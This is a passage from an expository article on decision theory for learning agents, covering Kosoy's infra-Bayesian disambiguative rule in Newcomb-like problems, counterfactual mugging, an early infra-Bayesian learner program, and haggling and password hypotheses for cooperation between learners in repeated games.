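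The agent still has to learn that it should decide early. Demski imagined a system that receives the source code of the whole situation, including the predictor and itself, and spends the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller, randomly chosen problems. It tries to maximise its score on each practice problem separately. It could then notice that deciding early leads to higher scores in problems of this kind. But it might notice too late, and Demski thought that taking both boxes would then probably be the best it could do.

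Demski had already explored a related method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent chooses its policy using a logical inductor at an early stage, when it knows too little to work out the prediction and can therefore believe that the prediction depends on its policy. This gives the right answer in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, but he called it "a dirty trick" that provides no insight.

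One difficulty is how long the agent should think before it chooses a policy. An agent whose thinking time grows with the logarithm of the number of days, for example, thinks only twice as long on day 1,000,000 as on day 1,000. It stays easy to predict but takes a very long time to become competent. An agent that thinks longer becomes competent sooner, but it may work out the prediction before it chooses a policy.

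Kosoy found deciding early "sort of reasonable", and responded with her construction, in which the agent learns that it does better by cooperating and avoiding programs that take a lot of compute. The predictor in that construction sees the agent's current state in every round as well as its source code. The agent can therefore test whether it does better when it is easy to predict, without needing a theory of when to stop thinking.

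### The last meeting

Demski also asked what happens if the agent expects never to meet such a predictor again. The agent then has no future meetings to give it a reason to take one box, and even a weak predictor can anticipate this. He added that if both sides know which meeting is the last, the losses may spread back to many earlier meetings.

Whether they do depends on the predictor. The table gives the totals over 100 equally weighted meetings for an agent that knows what the predictor does.

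| The predictor | The agent's moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies the last move, starting with C** | C 99 times, then D | 1,001 |
| **Foresees that the agent treats each prediction as settled** | D every time | 100 |
| **Simulates the agent's choice in each round** | C every time | 1,000 |

Cooperation does not unravel with the copying predictor. Taking both boxes in the ninety-ninth round would gain 1 but lose 10 in the hundredth, so the agent does that only in the last round. The predictor that relies on foresight leaves the box empty in the hundredth round whatever happened earlier, so taking one box in the ninety-ninth gains the agent nothing later. By backward induction, the box is empty in every round.

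A predictor that simulates each choice avoids the problem, because the agent's reason to take one box comes from the current round. Demski accepted that learning theory leads to one-boxing against a perfect predictor, regardless of discounting or commitments. His objection applies to weaker predictors that can still foresee a defection.

Uncertainty about which meeting will be the last also favors cooperation. If each meeting has probability c of being followed by another, the condition for cooperating with the copying predictor becomes 10cγᵐ > 1. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the agent takes one box if meetings are at most 160 steps apart.

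Kosoy's general reply was that the agents she finds interesting start out ignorant and need time to learn, so γ has to be near 1. If γ = 0.9 per round, the first ten rounds carry about 65% of the total weight, and an agent that spends them experimenting has little left to gain. If γ = 0.99, they carry less than 10%. This is a good reason to set aside very impatient agents, but it doesn't answer the objection about a known last meeting. An endless game has no last meeting, and if a long game does end, even a patient agent has no later meeting to care about once it reaches the last one.

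### Commitments that expire

An agent that can commit itself in a way the predictor sees doesn't need future meetings. Demski worried that a learner would make foolish commitments before it knew much about the world and suffer from them forever. Kosoy replied that commitments have to expire after a finite time.

In the running example, suppose the agent commits to taking one box for the next 20 rounds. If the predictor responds, the agent gains 9 per round compared with always defecting against it. If the opponent is an unconditional defector, the agent loses 1 per round. The commitment is worth making if the agent thinks the chance of a response is above 0.1. Against the defector, it reduces the agent's average payoff from 1 to about 0.82 with γ = 0.99, or to 0.98 with γ = 0.999. A permanent commitment would let the defector exploit the agent, reducing its average payoff to 0 for any γ.

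Demski disliked having to pick an arbitrary cutoff. Kosoy suggested that the agent might choose any finite cutoff as it goes along, and Demski listed several ways to do this. The agent could name a time limit, or name a time at which it will name the limit. More generally, it could count down through the ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. If it starts at the first infinite ordinal, its next step must be to a finite number, which it chooses only when it takes that step. Every such countdown ends, although nobody can say in advance how long it will take. Demski thought that any scheme should be judged by whether it helps the agent achieve a good bound on regret.

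He made an exception for commitment races, in which two agents each try to commit first so that the other has to adapt. In the bargaining game, if one player visibly commits to writing 9, the other can get at most 1. If both commit to 9 at the same time, both get nothing. An expiry date doesn't prevent this, because the commitment only has to last one round.

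## On which other prediction problems does this kind of learner choose well?

An infra-Bayesian learner can do well in most of the standard prediction problems, including some where the predictor responds to what the agent would have done if a coin had landed differently. Its choice rule is called disambiguative decision theory, which Kosoy stated and named at a 2025 conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. The rule can fail when the predictor responds to what the agent would do in a situation that never comes up. The first program to implement infra-Bayesian choice also picks the best policy in several of these problems, but in Newcomb's problem the programmers gave it a full description of the predictor.

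### The standard of comparison

Kosoy measures her rule against functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory*, 2017). If a predictor runs the same function, a different output would also mean a different prediction, so the theory recommends taking one box.

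Let P_π be the probabilities of the possible outcomes if the agent's policy is π and the predictor knows this. Functional decision theory picks the policy π with the lowest expected loss under P_π. Applying the theory requires knowing what would happen under each policy the agent might have, including how the predictor would respond. Kosoy thinks the theory is ill-defined at a deeper level, because nobody has explained how an agent could work out what would follow if a fixed function returned an output other than its actual one.

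It is odd to judge a rule by a theory one considers ill-defined. Kosoy has proposed another standard, by which a decision theory is good if its followers would never gain by committing to a choice in advance. Causal and evidential decision theory both fail this standard, since a causal decision theorist who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would like to commit to taking one box, and an evidential decision theorist would like to commit to refusing to pay in XOR blackmail.

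### The rule

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can contain *contributions*, which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a contradiction, such as the agent taking both boxes when an infallible predictor has foreseen that it will take one. If Θ is the set of contributions that the agent considers possible and L(x) is the loss in outcome x, Kosoy's rule is to choose the policy π that minimises

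max over θ in Θ of [ sum of θ(x)L(x) over the outcomes x that are consistent with π ].

An outcome is consistent with π if the agent does what π prescribes in that outcome. Θ does not specify the agent's policy, and the rule resolves this ambiguity by keeping only the outcomes consistent with one policy at a time. This is why the rule is called "disambiguative."

To apply the rule to a prediction problem, one builds Θ from the distributions P_π for all the policies. The agent then has to consider every policy π′ that the predictor might expect of it, and the rule becomes: minimise

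max over π′ of [ sum of P_π′(x)L(x) over the outcomes x that are consistent with π ].

In the running example, let the loss be 11 minus the payoff, so that the best payoff has a loss of 0. Kosoy scales losses to lie between 0 and 1, but dividing them all by 11 doesn't change any choice. With an infallible predictor, Newcomb's problem has the following losses.

| The agent's policy | The predictor expects C | The predictor expects D | Largest loss |
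|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1 | contradiction, 0 | 1 |
| **D** | contradiction, 0 | 10 | 10 |

The rule picks C. A contradiction has no outcome, so it adds no loss, which is as good for the agent as the best possible payoff. The worst case therefore never involves a wrong prediction. In earlier work, Kosoy and Appel got the same effect by supposing that an agent that contradicts the prediction goes to "Nirvana", where its reward is infinite.

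Without Kosoy's rule, an agent that knows the predictor's exact rule is guaranteed a payoff of only 1, because in the worst case the predictor has played D although the agent is about to play C. Kosoy's rule counts this case as a contradiction, which raises the guarantee to 10.

### Pseudocausality and stability

Kosoy's rule and functional decision theory agree, even in a single round, on problems that Kosoy calls *formally causal*. A problem is formally causal if P_π and P_π′ give the same probability to every outcome consistent with both π and π′, so that the policy matters only through what the agent actually does. Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor meets this condition because no outcome is consistent both with taking one box and with taking two. It looks exactly like an ordinary environment in which taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1.

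*Pseudocausality* is a weaker condition. A problem is pseudocausal if, for any two policies π and π′,

if every outcome that can occur under π is consistent with π′, then P_π = P_π′.

The first half of the condition means that an agent following π never reaches a situation where π′ prescribes a different action. In that case, pseudocausality requires the predictor to treat the two policies alike. Outcomes may depend on what the agent would do in situations it might have met, but not on what it would do in situations of probability zero.

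Kosoy considers this a natural requirement because no real agent is absolutely certain which problem it faces. If something happens that the agent thought had probability zero, it should conclude that it was wrong about the problem, so its plans for that situation are irrelevant to the problem it had in mind.

*Stability* is weaker still. A problem is stable if it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with π* is optimal too. Here "optimal" means optimal according to functional decision theory. A stable problem may depend on choices in situations of probability zero, as long as this never makes a bad policy indistinguishable from π*. Every pseudocausal problem is stable, but the converse is false. (Some expositions use the word "pseudocausality" for stability.)

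Kosoy proved that for every stable problem, her rule and functional decision theory agree when there are enough rounds. Problems that are close to unstable need more rounds. A similar result holds for discounted losses as γ approaches 1.

The theorem is about an agent that already has the right description of the problem. It matters for learning because if a learner has this description among its hypotheses and does as well as the description guarantees, its losses must end up nearly optimal. But the regret bounds of Kosoy, Appel and Pathak are for sets of ordinary probability distributions, so they don't show how quickly an agent can learn hypotheses that contain contradictions.

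### A Prisoner's Dilemma against oneself

A predictor tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then plays C or D, and the predictor plays the move it expects the agent would have made if the coin had landed the other way. With the same payoffs as before, an agent that always plays C gets 10 and one that always plays D gets 1. An agent that plays C after heads and D after tails gets 0 after heads and 11 after tails, for an average of 5.5.

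A causal decision theorist who has seen heads treats the prediction about tails as fixed, and defects to gain 1. According to Kosoy, an evidential theorist also defects, whatever they believe about their own policy. This seems too strong, because someone sure that they would play the same way after either result should take their own C after heads as evidence that the predictor expects C after tails.

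Kosoy's rule doesn't guarantee cooperation in a single round either. Suppose the agent always plays C, but the predictor expects C after heads and D after tails. After heads, the agent plays C against D and has a loss of 11. After tails, it contradicts the prediction, which adds no loss. The total loss is ½ × 11 = 5.5, compared with 1 when the prediction is correct. Playing C after only one of the two coin results also has a maximum loss of 5.5, so the rule permits any of these policies.

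Repetition breaks the tie. If the predictor keeps expecting D after tails, an agent that always plays C will contradict it the first time the coin lands tails. The chance of getting through k such rounds without a contradiction is only 1 in 2^k. Over n rounds, the largest average loss of always playing C is therefore

max over k of (½)^k × (1 + 10k/n),

where k is the number of rounds with a wrong prediction. This comes to 5.5 for one round, 3 for two rounds and 1 for ten or more. Cooperating after only one of the results still has a loss of at least 5.5, and always defecting has a loss of 10. The agent therefore prefers cooperating every time to these alternatives from two rounds on.

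Kosoy gives a similar example with no temptation to defect. After seeing the coin, the agent presses one of three buttons. The safe button gives a reward of 3. The left and right buttons give 4 if the predictor expects that the agent would have pressed the same button after the other result, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to choose left or right in advance and press it whatever the coin shows. But a causal or evidential agent that thinks it was equally likely to have pressed any of the three values left and right at 4/3 each, so it presses the safe button. An agent that expects to press the safe button will also press it, which confirms the expectation and gives the agent no reason to change. The problem is pseudocausal, so Kosoy's rule finds the best policy if the agent plays often enough.

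### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor again tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it expects the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains $4,950 on average, and one that would refuse gains nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and brings no gain, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing.

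The table applies Kosoy's rule, with losses measured from the best outcome, $10,000. Paying has a loss of 10,100, and getting nothing has a loss of 10,000.

| The agent's policy | The predictor expects payment | The predictor expects refusal | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | ½ × 10,100 + ½ × 0 = 5,050 | ½ × 10,000 = 5,000 | 5,050 |
| **Refuse** | ½ × 0 = 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Two of the entries have only one term because the agent contradicts the prediction after heads. One round is enough for the rule to pick paying.

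The agent also follows this policy after it sees heads, because infra-Bayesian updating keeps track of the loss from the branch that didn't happen. If the predictor expects refusal, the tails branch contributes a loss of 5,000 and refusing adds another 5,000, for a total of 10,000. If the predictor expects payment, the tails branch contributes nothing and paying adds 5,050. These are the same totals the agent compared before the toss, so it pays the $100.

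In 2019, in the discussion of Finnveden's post, Kosoy held that a learner couldn't be expected to pay the mugger unless it could commit itself. Her hypotheses at that time described how the world responds to the agent's actions. Under such hypotheses, an action after heads can affect only what comes later, not what the agent would have received if the same toss had landed tails. A learner that refuses saves $100 each time and observes no loss from refusing. Kosoy has since argued that no Bayesian learner restricted to such hypotheses converges to paying, however often it meets the mugger.

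Infra-Bayesianism changed the kind of hypothesis the agent can have. The AXRP interview with Vanessa Kosoy (2021) introduces it as a theory for environments that simulate what an agent will do later and treat the agent better or worse now. A hypothesis can now include the policy that the predictor expects, and contradictions keep that policy in line with the agent's own. The agent evaluates its whole policy and then has no reason to abandon it, so it no longer needs a separate act of commitment.

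### When both boxes are transparent

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the $10 box is full before it chooses. In one version, the predictor responds to what the agent would do if it saw that the box was full, and in the other, to what it would do if it saw that the box was empty.

In one version, the predictor leaves the $10 box empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. Suppose for simplicity that the agent always takes both boxes when it sees that the $10 box is full. Its best policy is then to leave the $1 behind if the $10 box is empty. The predictor fills the box for an agent with this policy, so the agent takes both boxes, gets $11, and never has to leave the $1 behind.

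This problem isn't pseudocausal, because the predictor treats two policies differently even though both are consistent with the same outcome. This agent always finds the box full and takes both boxes, which is also consistent with a policy of always taking both. The problem is still stable, and Kosoy's rule chooses correctly in a single round. An agent that plans to take both boxes has a largest loss of 10, when the predictor correctly expects this. An agent that plans to take only the empty box would contradict that prediction, so its largest loss is 0.

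In the other version, the predictor fills the box if and only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent always takes both boxes when it sees that the box is empty. The best policy is then to leave the $1 behind when the box is full, which pays $10, whereas a policy of always taking both pays $1.

| On seeing a full box, the agent | The predictor expects one box | The predictor expects both | Largest loss |
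|---|---|---|---|
| **takes one** | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **takes both** | contradiction, 0 | 10 | 10 |

Kosoy's rule is indifferent between the two policies. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, the agent sees an empty box and takes both. It never sees a full box, so it can never show that the prediction was wrong. The problem is unstable, and repeating it doesn't help. The agent might still choose the better policy by luck in this example, but Kosoy notes that one can construct a variant in which her rule strictly prefers the worse one.

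A little noise repairs this. Suppose that the predictor fills the box with probability ε even when it expects the agent to take both. A predictor with the wrong expectation would then sometimes show the agent a full box, and the agent would contradict it by taking only that one. Over n rounds, the largest average loss of an agent that takes one box is

max over k of (1 − ε)^k × (1 + 9k/n),

where k is again the number of rounds with a wrong prediction. With ε = 0.05, the figures are as follows.

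| Rounds | Takes one when the box is full | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 9.03 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 9.5 |

The two policies tie in a single round, and taking one box is better from the second round on. The guarantee reaches its full value, a payoff of 10 per round, after about 170 rounds, or about 9,000 with ε = 0.001. Real predictors make mistakes, so the noisy version is more realistic, but an agent facing a very accurate predictor may need many rounds before the rule clearly favours the right policy.

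The next table compares Kosoy's rule with the two older theories. "Undefined" means that evidential decision theory would have to condition on an observation that has probability zero under some policies.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Kosoy's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | wrong | right | right |
| **XOR blackmail** | right | wrong | right |
| **Counterfactual mugging** | wrong | wrong | right |
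| **Transparent, depends on the choice at an empty box** | wrong | undefined | right |
| **Transparent, depends on the choice at a full box** | wrong | undefined | can fail |
| **The same with noise** | wrong | wrong | right if repeated |

"Right" here means in agreement with functional decision theory. A causal decision theorist would dispute this standard, because they think an agent who sees $11 on the table and takes only $10 has made a mistake.

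### The choice of zero

Kosoy points out that adding the same constant to every loss can change what her rule recommends, which is odd because such a constant makes no difference in most decision theories. The recommendation can change because a contradiction always counts as a loss of 0, while the constant changes the loss of every real outcome.

The Prisoner's Dilemma against oneself shows the effect. In a single round, always cooperating tied with cooperating after only one of the two results, each with a largest loss of 5.5. If 10 is added to every loss, always cooperating has a loss of 11 when the prediction is correct and ½ × 21 = 10.5 when the predictor expects D after tails, so its largest loss is 11. Cooperating after only one result has a largest loss of ½ × 21 + ½ × 10 = 15.5, so the agent always cooperates, without any repetition.

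If the constant grows without limit, the agent eventually considers only predictions that its policy has no chance of contradicting. Kosoy calls the result idealised disambiguative decision theory. Added constants don't change its recommendations, and in stable problems every policy it recommends is optimal in a single round. In pseudocausal problems, agents that follow it also don't need to bind themselves in advance.

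Kosoy nevertheless thinks that the idealised rule is incompatible with learning, because a tiny change in a probability can completely change which choice is best under the rule. In transparent Newcomb, taking one box is best if ε is one in a billion, but both choices are equally good if ε is exactly zero. No agent could tell these cases apart in a reasonable number of rounds. The original rule changes gradually with ε, but somebody has to choose the zero point. Kosoy suspects that learning theory may explain why this choice is unavoidable, since the theory requires losses to have fixed bounds, but she has not yet given the explanation.

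### The first working program

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner in 2026. Their agent stores a finite set of weighted distributions with offsets, keeping only those that could determine a worst case. In each round it calculates the worst-case value of each candidate policy, including any randomized ones, and picks the policy with the highest value. It then draws an action from that policy and updates on what it observes.

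In their version of Newcomb's problem, which has the running payoffs, the predictor reads the policy and not the action. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor fills the box with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor fills the box with probability p, the agent's probability of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α = 0.5 fills it half the time whatever the agent does. With α = 0.8, always taking one box pays 8 on average and always taking both pays 3. The agent took both boxes when α was below 0.55 and one box when it was above, as an expected-payoff maximiser would. It earned the best possible average payoff in simulations of 1,000 rounds.

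A perfect predictor of this kind matches only the learner's probability of cooperating, which leads learners that compare actions towards defection. The new agent avoids this because it compares policies. It had the full description of the predictor from the start, so it learned nothing in this test and had as much reason to take one box in every round.

The test also involved no uncertainty between hypotheses, so planning for the worst case made no difference to the agent's choices. Any program that was given the same description and maximised expected payoff over policies would have chosen the same way. It is still unknown whether an infra-Bayesian agent would discover for itself that a predictor responds to its policy.

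Aryal and colleagues report optimal behaviour in three other problems: Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version, and a coordination game. Some of these require the agent to randomise, which it can do because its candidates include mixed policies. They report no tests on counterfactual mugging or transparent Newcomb, where Kosoy's rule differs most from the older theories.

### What caution costs

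In the bandit experiments with risky and safe worlds, which involved no predictor, the program did learn from experience which arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm was the trapped one, which occasionally lost 1,000.

The reported figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of disaster at each pull of the trapped arm. If those settings are right, the cautious agent's median regret in mostly risky worlds corresponds to one pull of that arm. A Bayesian agent that wrongly thought risk unlikely pulled it about 64 times in the median run. Disaster occurred in 65% of its runs and 4% of the cautious agent's. Thompson sampling, a common method in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it, did little better than the Bayesian agent, with disasters in 64.5% of runs.

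In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent's median regret corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100 and losing an average of 0.4 each time. The agent avoids the better arm because that arm might be trapped, and while avoiding it, the agent gathers no evidence that it is safe. The regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

In another experiment, the agent's only information was that the first arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 lay between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second's lay between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both could change every round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had given more reward for a long time, since an adversary could have arranged this to lure it. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over these ranges would also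 choose the second arm, so the agent has an advantage here only over Bayesians with less fortunate priors.

The same caution could stop an agent from ever learning to take one box. Suppose the agent believes that either the predictor matches its moves or the opaque box is always empty, but assigns neither possibility a probability. Taking one box then pays 10 or 0, while taking both pays 1 in either case. The agent takes both because that has the better worst case. It then always finds the opaque box empty, which is consistent with both possibilities, so it never changes its mind.

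The learner that starts with the best guarantee treats these as two separate hypotheses. It tests the one that guarantees 10 by taking one box, and finds the box full. But in the bandit experiment, the same optimism would have led it to assume the world was safe and pull the trapped arm. So whether an infra-Bayesian agent discovers cooperation depends on which possibilities its designer combines into one hypothesis and which the agent tests separately.

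## Do two learning agents come to cooperate with each other?

Two learning agents can come to cooperate, but nobody has proved that they generally will. A predictor that simulates the agent follows a fixed rule that rewards cooperation, so the agent only has to discover the rule. Another learner has its own payoffs, tries to get a payoff of 11 at the agent's expense, and changes its behaviour as it learns. It may also be as complex as the agent, in which case none of the agent's hypotheses can describe it fully.

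### The grain-of-truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if Bayesian learners in a repeated game each give some probability to the strategy the other really uses, and play their best reply to what they expect, their forecasts become accurate and their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. A prior that gives the other player's real strategy some probability contains a "grain of truth", but this condition is hard to meet.

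A small example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose two very patient Bayesians each assign probability only to three strategies for the other player: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. The best plan for each is to defect in the first round as a test. If the other player always cooperates, the tester can gain 1 in every later round by defecting. If the other player uses tit-for-tat, the tester loses about 9, and then they can cooperate. But this plan is not one of the three strategies. Both players defect in the first round, which fits only "always defect", so each becomes certain that the other will always defect. They then defect forever and get 1 each per round.

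Adding the missing strategy to the list may not help, because it changes what each player expects and therefore its best reply, which may also be missing. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call this a circular dependency. A solution needs a list that already contains the best replies of players who reason with that list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed such a list in 2016 using reflective oracles. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that develops an idea of Kosoy's, objects that all the players must use the same oracle, chosen arbitrarily from an enormous range.

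A learner with incomplete hypotheses doesn't need a full description of the other player. The hypothesis "anything may happen" is true of every opponent, so two such learners each get an average payoff of at least 1 in the long run. Kosoy notes that this more or less gives convergence to Nash equilibria in two-player games, but finds the result disappointing. By the folk theorem, any achievable payoffs above what the players can guarantee themselves belong to some equilibrium, so the equilibrium they reach could be cooperation or something much worse.

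### Two simple learners

Two copies of the learner each start with three hypotheses: "the other player always plays C", "the other player plays C when I do" and "anything may happen". Both defect in the first round, which refutes the first hypothesis. They then try the second hypothesis at the same time, so they cooperate from the second round on.

This success depends on timing. Suppose the second learner also has the hypothesis "if I defected in the previous round, the other player plays C now". With γ = 0.99, this hypothesis guarantees about 10.9, so the learner tries it before "C is met by C".

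| Round | First learner follows | Second learner follows | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | always C | always C | (D,D) |
| **2** | C is met by C | C follows my D | (C,D) |
| **3** | anything may happen | C follows my D | (D,D) |
| **4** | anything may happen | C is met by C | (D,C) |
| **5 onwards** | anything may happen | anything may happen | (D,D) |

Both learners offer to cooperate, but they do so two rounds apart. The other learner defects each time, and neither tries again. To recover, they need hypotheses that lead them to cooperate at other times.

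### Haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes what might happen if the learners have many more hypotheses. A learner's *demand* is the payoff guaranteed by the hypothesis it is following. Both learners start with high demands, because hypotheses under which the other player can be exploited are simple and guarantee a high payoff. Both defect, which refutes these hypotheses, and they move on to others that guarantee slightly less. Their demands keep falling until both can be met at once.

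The post's Prisoner's Dilemma has smaller payoffs than the running example: 3 for defecting alone, 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 0 for cooperating alone. In this game, demands x and y are compatible if

x + 2y ≤ 6 and 2x + y ≤ 6.

If both learners demand 2.4, their demands are incompatible, so at least one will eventually see its hypothesis refuted. If both demand 2, they can meet both demands by always cooperating. If one demands 1.8 and the other 2.1, they can meet both demands if they cooperate in nine rounds out of ten and the one demanding 2.1 defects alone in the tenth.

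The outcome depends on how quickly each learner's demand falls. A learner with fewer ambitious hypotheses runs out of them sooner and concedes first.

| The first learner is | Likely long-run play | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **about as ambitious as the second** | (C,C) | 2 and 2 |
| **slightly less ambitious** | mostly (C,C), sometimes (C,D) | for example, 1.8 and 2.1 |
| **much less ambitious** | probably (D,D) | 1 and 1 |

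In the last case, the first learner's demand drops to 1 while the second's is still much higher. The first might find a hypothesis under which it always cooperates and the second defects in half the rounds, which gives them payoffs of 1 and 2.5. But the hypothesis "anything may happen" also guarantees the first learner 1, is simpler, and can never be refuted. The first learner will therefore probably settle on that hypothesis and defect, and the second can then get no more than 1 either.

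With the running payoffs, a player loses more by conceding. If both players cooperate in a share k of the rounds and the second defects alone in the rest, the first averages 10k and the second 11 − k. At k = 0.1, the first averages 1, which is 9 less than under full cooperation, and the second averages 10.9, which is 0.9 more.

This gives a designer a reason to build a learner that concedes slowly, because it gets more than an equal share against an opponent that concedes slightly faster. But if every designer does this, haggling takes longer, and a learner that holds out far longer than its opponent may end up with 1 instead of 10.

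### Passwords

Besides having compatible demands, the learners have to start cooperating at the same time. The post gives them *password hypotheses* for this purpose. Under a password hypothesis, the other player may do anything until the agent plays a particular sequence of moves, the password. After that, the other player repeats a fixed cycle of moves as long as the agent plays its own part in the cycle. If the agent makes a wrong move, it has to enter the password again.

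Entering a password only delays the agent's attempt to cooperate, by an amount that depends on the password's length. The other learner doesn't require a password.

In the example above, suppose that the first learner also has the hypothesis "after I defect four times in a row, whenever I play C, the other agent does too", and the second has the same hypothesis but with two defections. The first learner starts its four defections in round 3, after its offer in round 2 has failed. The second starts its two in round 5, after its offer has failed. Both finish in round 6 and play C in round 7. Nothing refutes either hypothesis after that, so they cooperate forever.

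These lengths were chosen to match. The post argues informally that learners with enough passwords will find a match by chance. Suppose a learner's hypotheses have at most N states and passwords make up a share s of its prior. It then tries a new password roughly every N/s rounds. If N = 20 and s = 0.1, that is every 200 rounds. Two learners then have 200², or 40,000, combinations of timings. The number of passwords grows roughly as 2ᴺ, which is about a million here, so the learners should find a match before they run out.

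The learners may still take a long time to cooperate. If the timings were independent, they would match about once in 200 attempts, or once in 40,000 rounds. Even with γ = 0.9999, the first 40,000 rounds account for 98% of the total weight, so a learner would need a γ much closer to 1 to gain much from the eventual cooperation.

The argument also assumes that the learner tries passwords in random order, but the learner chooses randomly only among hypotheses with exactly the same guaranteed value. When γ is below 1, a longer password has a slightly lower guaranteed value, because the worst case includes more bad rounds before cooperation starts. A learner that always chose the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value would therefore try shorter passwords first.

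### What is proved about haggling

The post proves a guarantee only for a single patient learner, and this guarantee secures each of the two agents at least 1. Whether they do better is conjecture.

Each learner has finitely many hypotheses, so it eventually stops switching, and the two players' moves settle into a repeating cycle. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* makes two conjectures about this cycle. Both involve *Pareto-optimal* outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse.

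The first conjecture is about games with a single Pareto-optimal outcome, such as the stag hunt, where hunters do best if they all go after the stag, but each can catch only a rabbit alone. Under the conjecture, if passwords keep a fixed share of each learner's prior and vary enough in length, the probability that the learners reach the best outcome approaches 1 as their hypotheses are allowed more states. The conjecture doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C) are all Pareto-optimal.

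The second conjecture is that, in any two-player game, either the cycle is close to a Pareto-optimal outcome, or one player gets only what it can guarantee itself and the other plays its best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always defecting, and the best reply is to defect too. The conjecture could therefore be true even if learners often ended up at (D,D).

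The argument for the Prisoner's Dilemma has further gaps. By the time the learners' demands are compatible, they may have accidentally refuted the passwords they need. The post proposes looser password hypotheses, which tolerate small deviations, as a possible solution. Learners that plan to cooperate in only some rounds also have to keep their cycles synchronized, and the post offers no solution for this.

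The learners also stop exploring once they settle. A learner that kept looking for something better would occasionally deviate from the cycle and might refute the other's hypothesis. They would both then have to haggle again with longer passwords.

Kosoy once claimed that such learners converge to Pareto-optimal outcomes, under assumptions she said were not yet fully understood. In a later review of the post, which she had supervised, she wrote that the argument was still informal and that there was not even a rigorous conjecture. She considers the idea potentially important, but "the jury is still very much out". She has also observed that the learners don't seem to model each other's minds, and instead try things until something works.

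With three players, haggling can settle on a bad outcome even if it works as intended. In one of the post's examples, each player names another. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets 1/3. The learners all start by demanding 5/12, so two of them soon pair up. The average payoff is then 5/18, which is less than the 1/3 each player would have got if no two had named each other.

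### Should good agents be expected to reach such outcomes?

In the discussion of Finnveden's post, Kosoy doubted that every group of good agents should converge to a Pareto-optimal outcome. Demski agreed that no agent can do this with arbitrary partners, but thought it reasonable to ask for an algorithm that does so with agents that use the same algorithm and is still very hard to exploit. Kosoy asked how similar two algorithms would have to be to count as the same, and whether cooperating with such agents would make an agent do worse in other situations.

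Pavlov, a rule for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, meets the first part of Demski's standard but not the second. A Pavlov player repeats its last move if it earned 10 or 11, and switches if it earned 0 or 1. If one of two cooperating Pavlov players defects by mistake, the other gets 0 and switches to defecting, while the defector gets 11 and keeps defecting. Both then get 1, so they switch back to cooperating. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting until another mistake occurred.

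An unconditional defector can exploit Pavlov, however. Pavlov alternates between C and D against it and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 6. The defector could get 10 by cooperating, so a patient opponent has no reason to exploit Pavlov in the running example. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the defector averages 2, the same as for cooperating, and any discounting makes defection better because the larger payoff comes first. Pavlov also needs to be told in advance which payoffs are good enough to stay with, whereas a haggling learner finds this out by lowering its demands.

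Kosoy moved towards Demski's view after realising that an older idea of hers, *thermodynamic equilibrium*, might apply to repeated games. Roughly, players favour better strategies but choose with some randomness, and the equilibrium is what they do as the randomness shrinks to zero. She claimed that if strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can depend only on the opponent's last move, mutual cooperation is the only thermodynamic equilibrium as γ approaches 1. She was "rather confident" that a more careful version of this claim would be a theorem, but did not give a proof.

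Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium under this restriction, so the randomness has to rule it out. It might do so because a very patient player facing an unconditional defector gets about 1 from either tit-for-tat or constant defection, so a player who chooses with slight randomness would use tit-for-tat quite often. Once that player uses tit-for-tat more than one time in ten, its opponent does better by always cooperating, which earns 10 against tit-for-tat, than by always defecting, which earns 1 against both strategies.

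Cooperation is more robust. Among cooperators, tit-for-tat and constant cooperation earn the same, so players might use each half the time. A defector would average 6 against this mixture, well below the 10 a cooperator earns. This is only a sketch, and the result depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a defector would average 2, the same as a cooperator.

Kosoy also made what she called a bold conjecture that, in a much wider class of games, every thermodynamic equilibrium is Pareto-optimal as γ approaches 1. The conjecture assumes that strategies have finitely many states, and it may also need to exclude permanent punishments like GRIM's. She hoped that suitable learners would converge to such equilibria, but that would require a separate proof.

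### Learners that predict themselves

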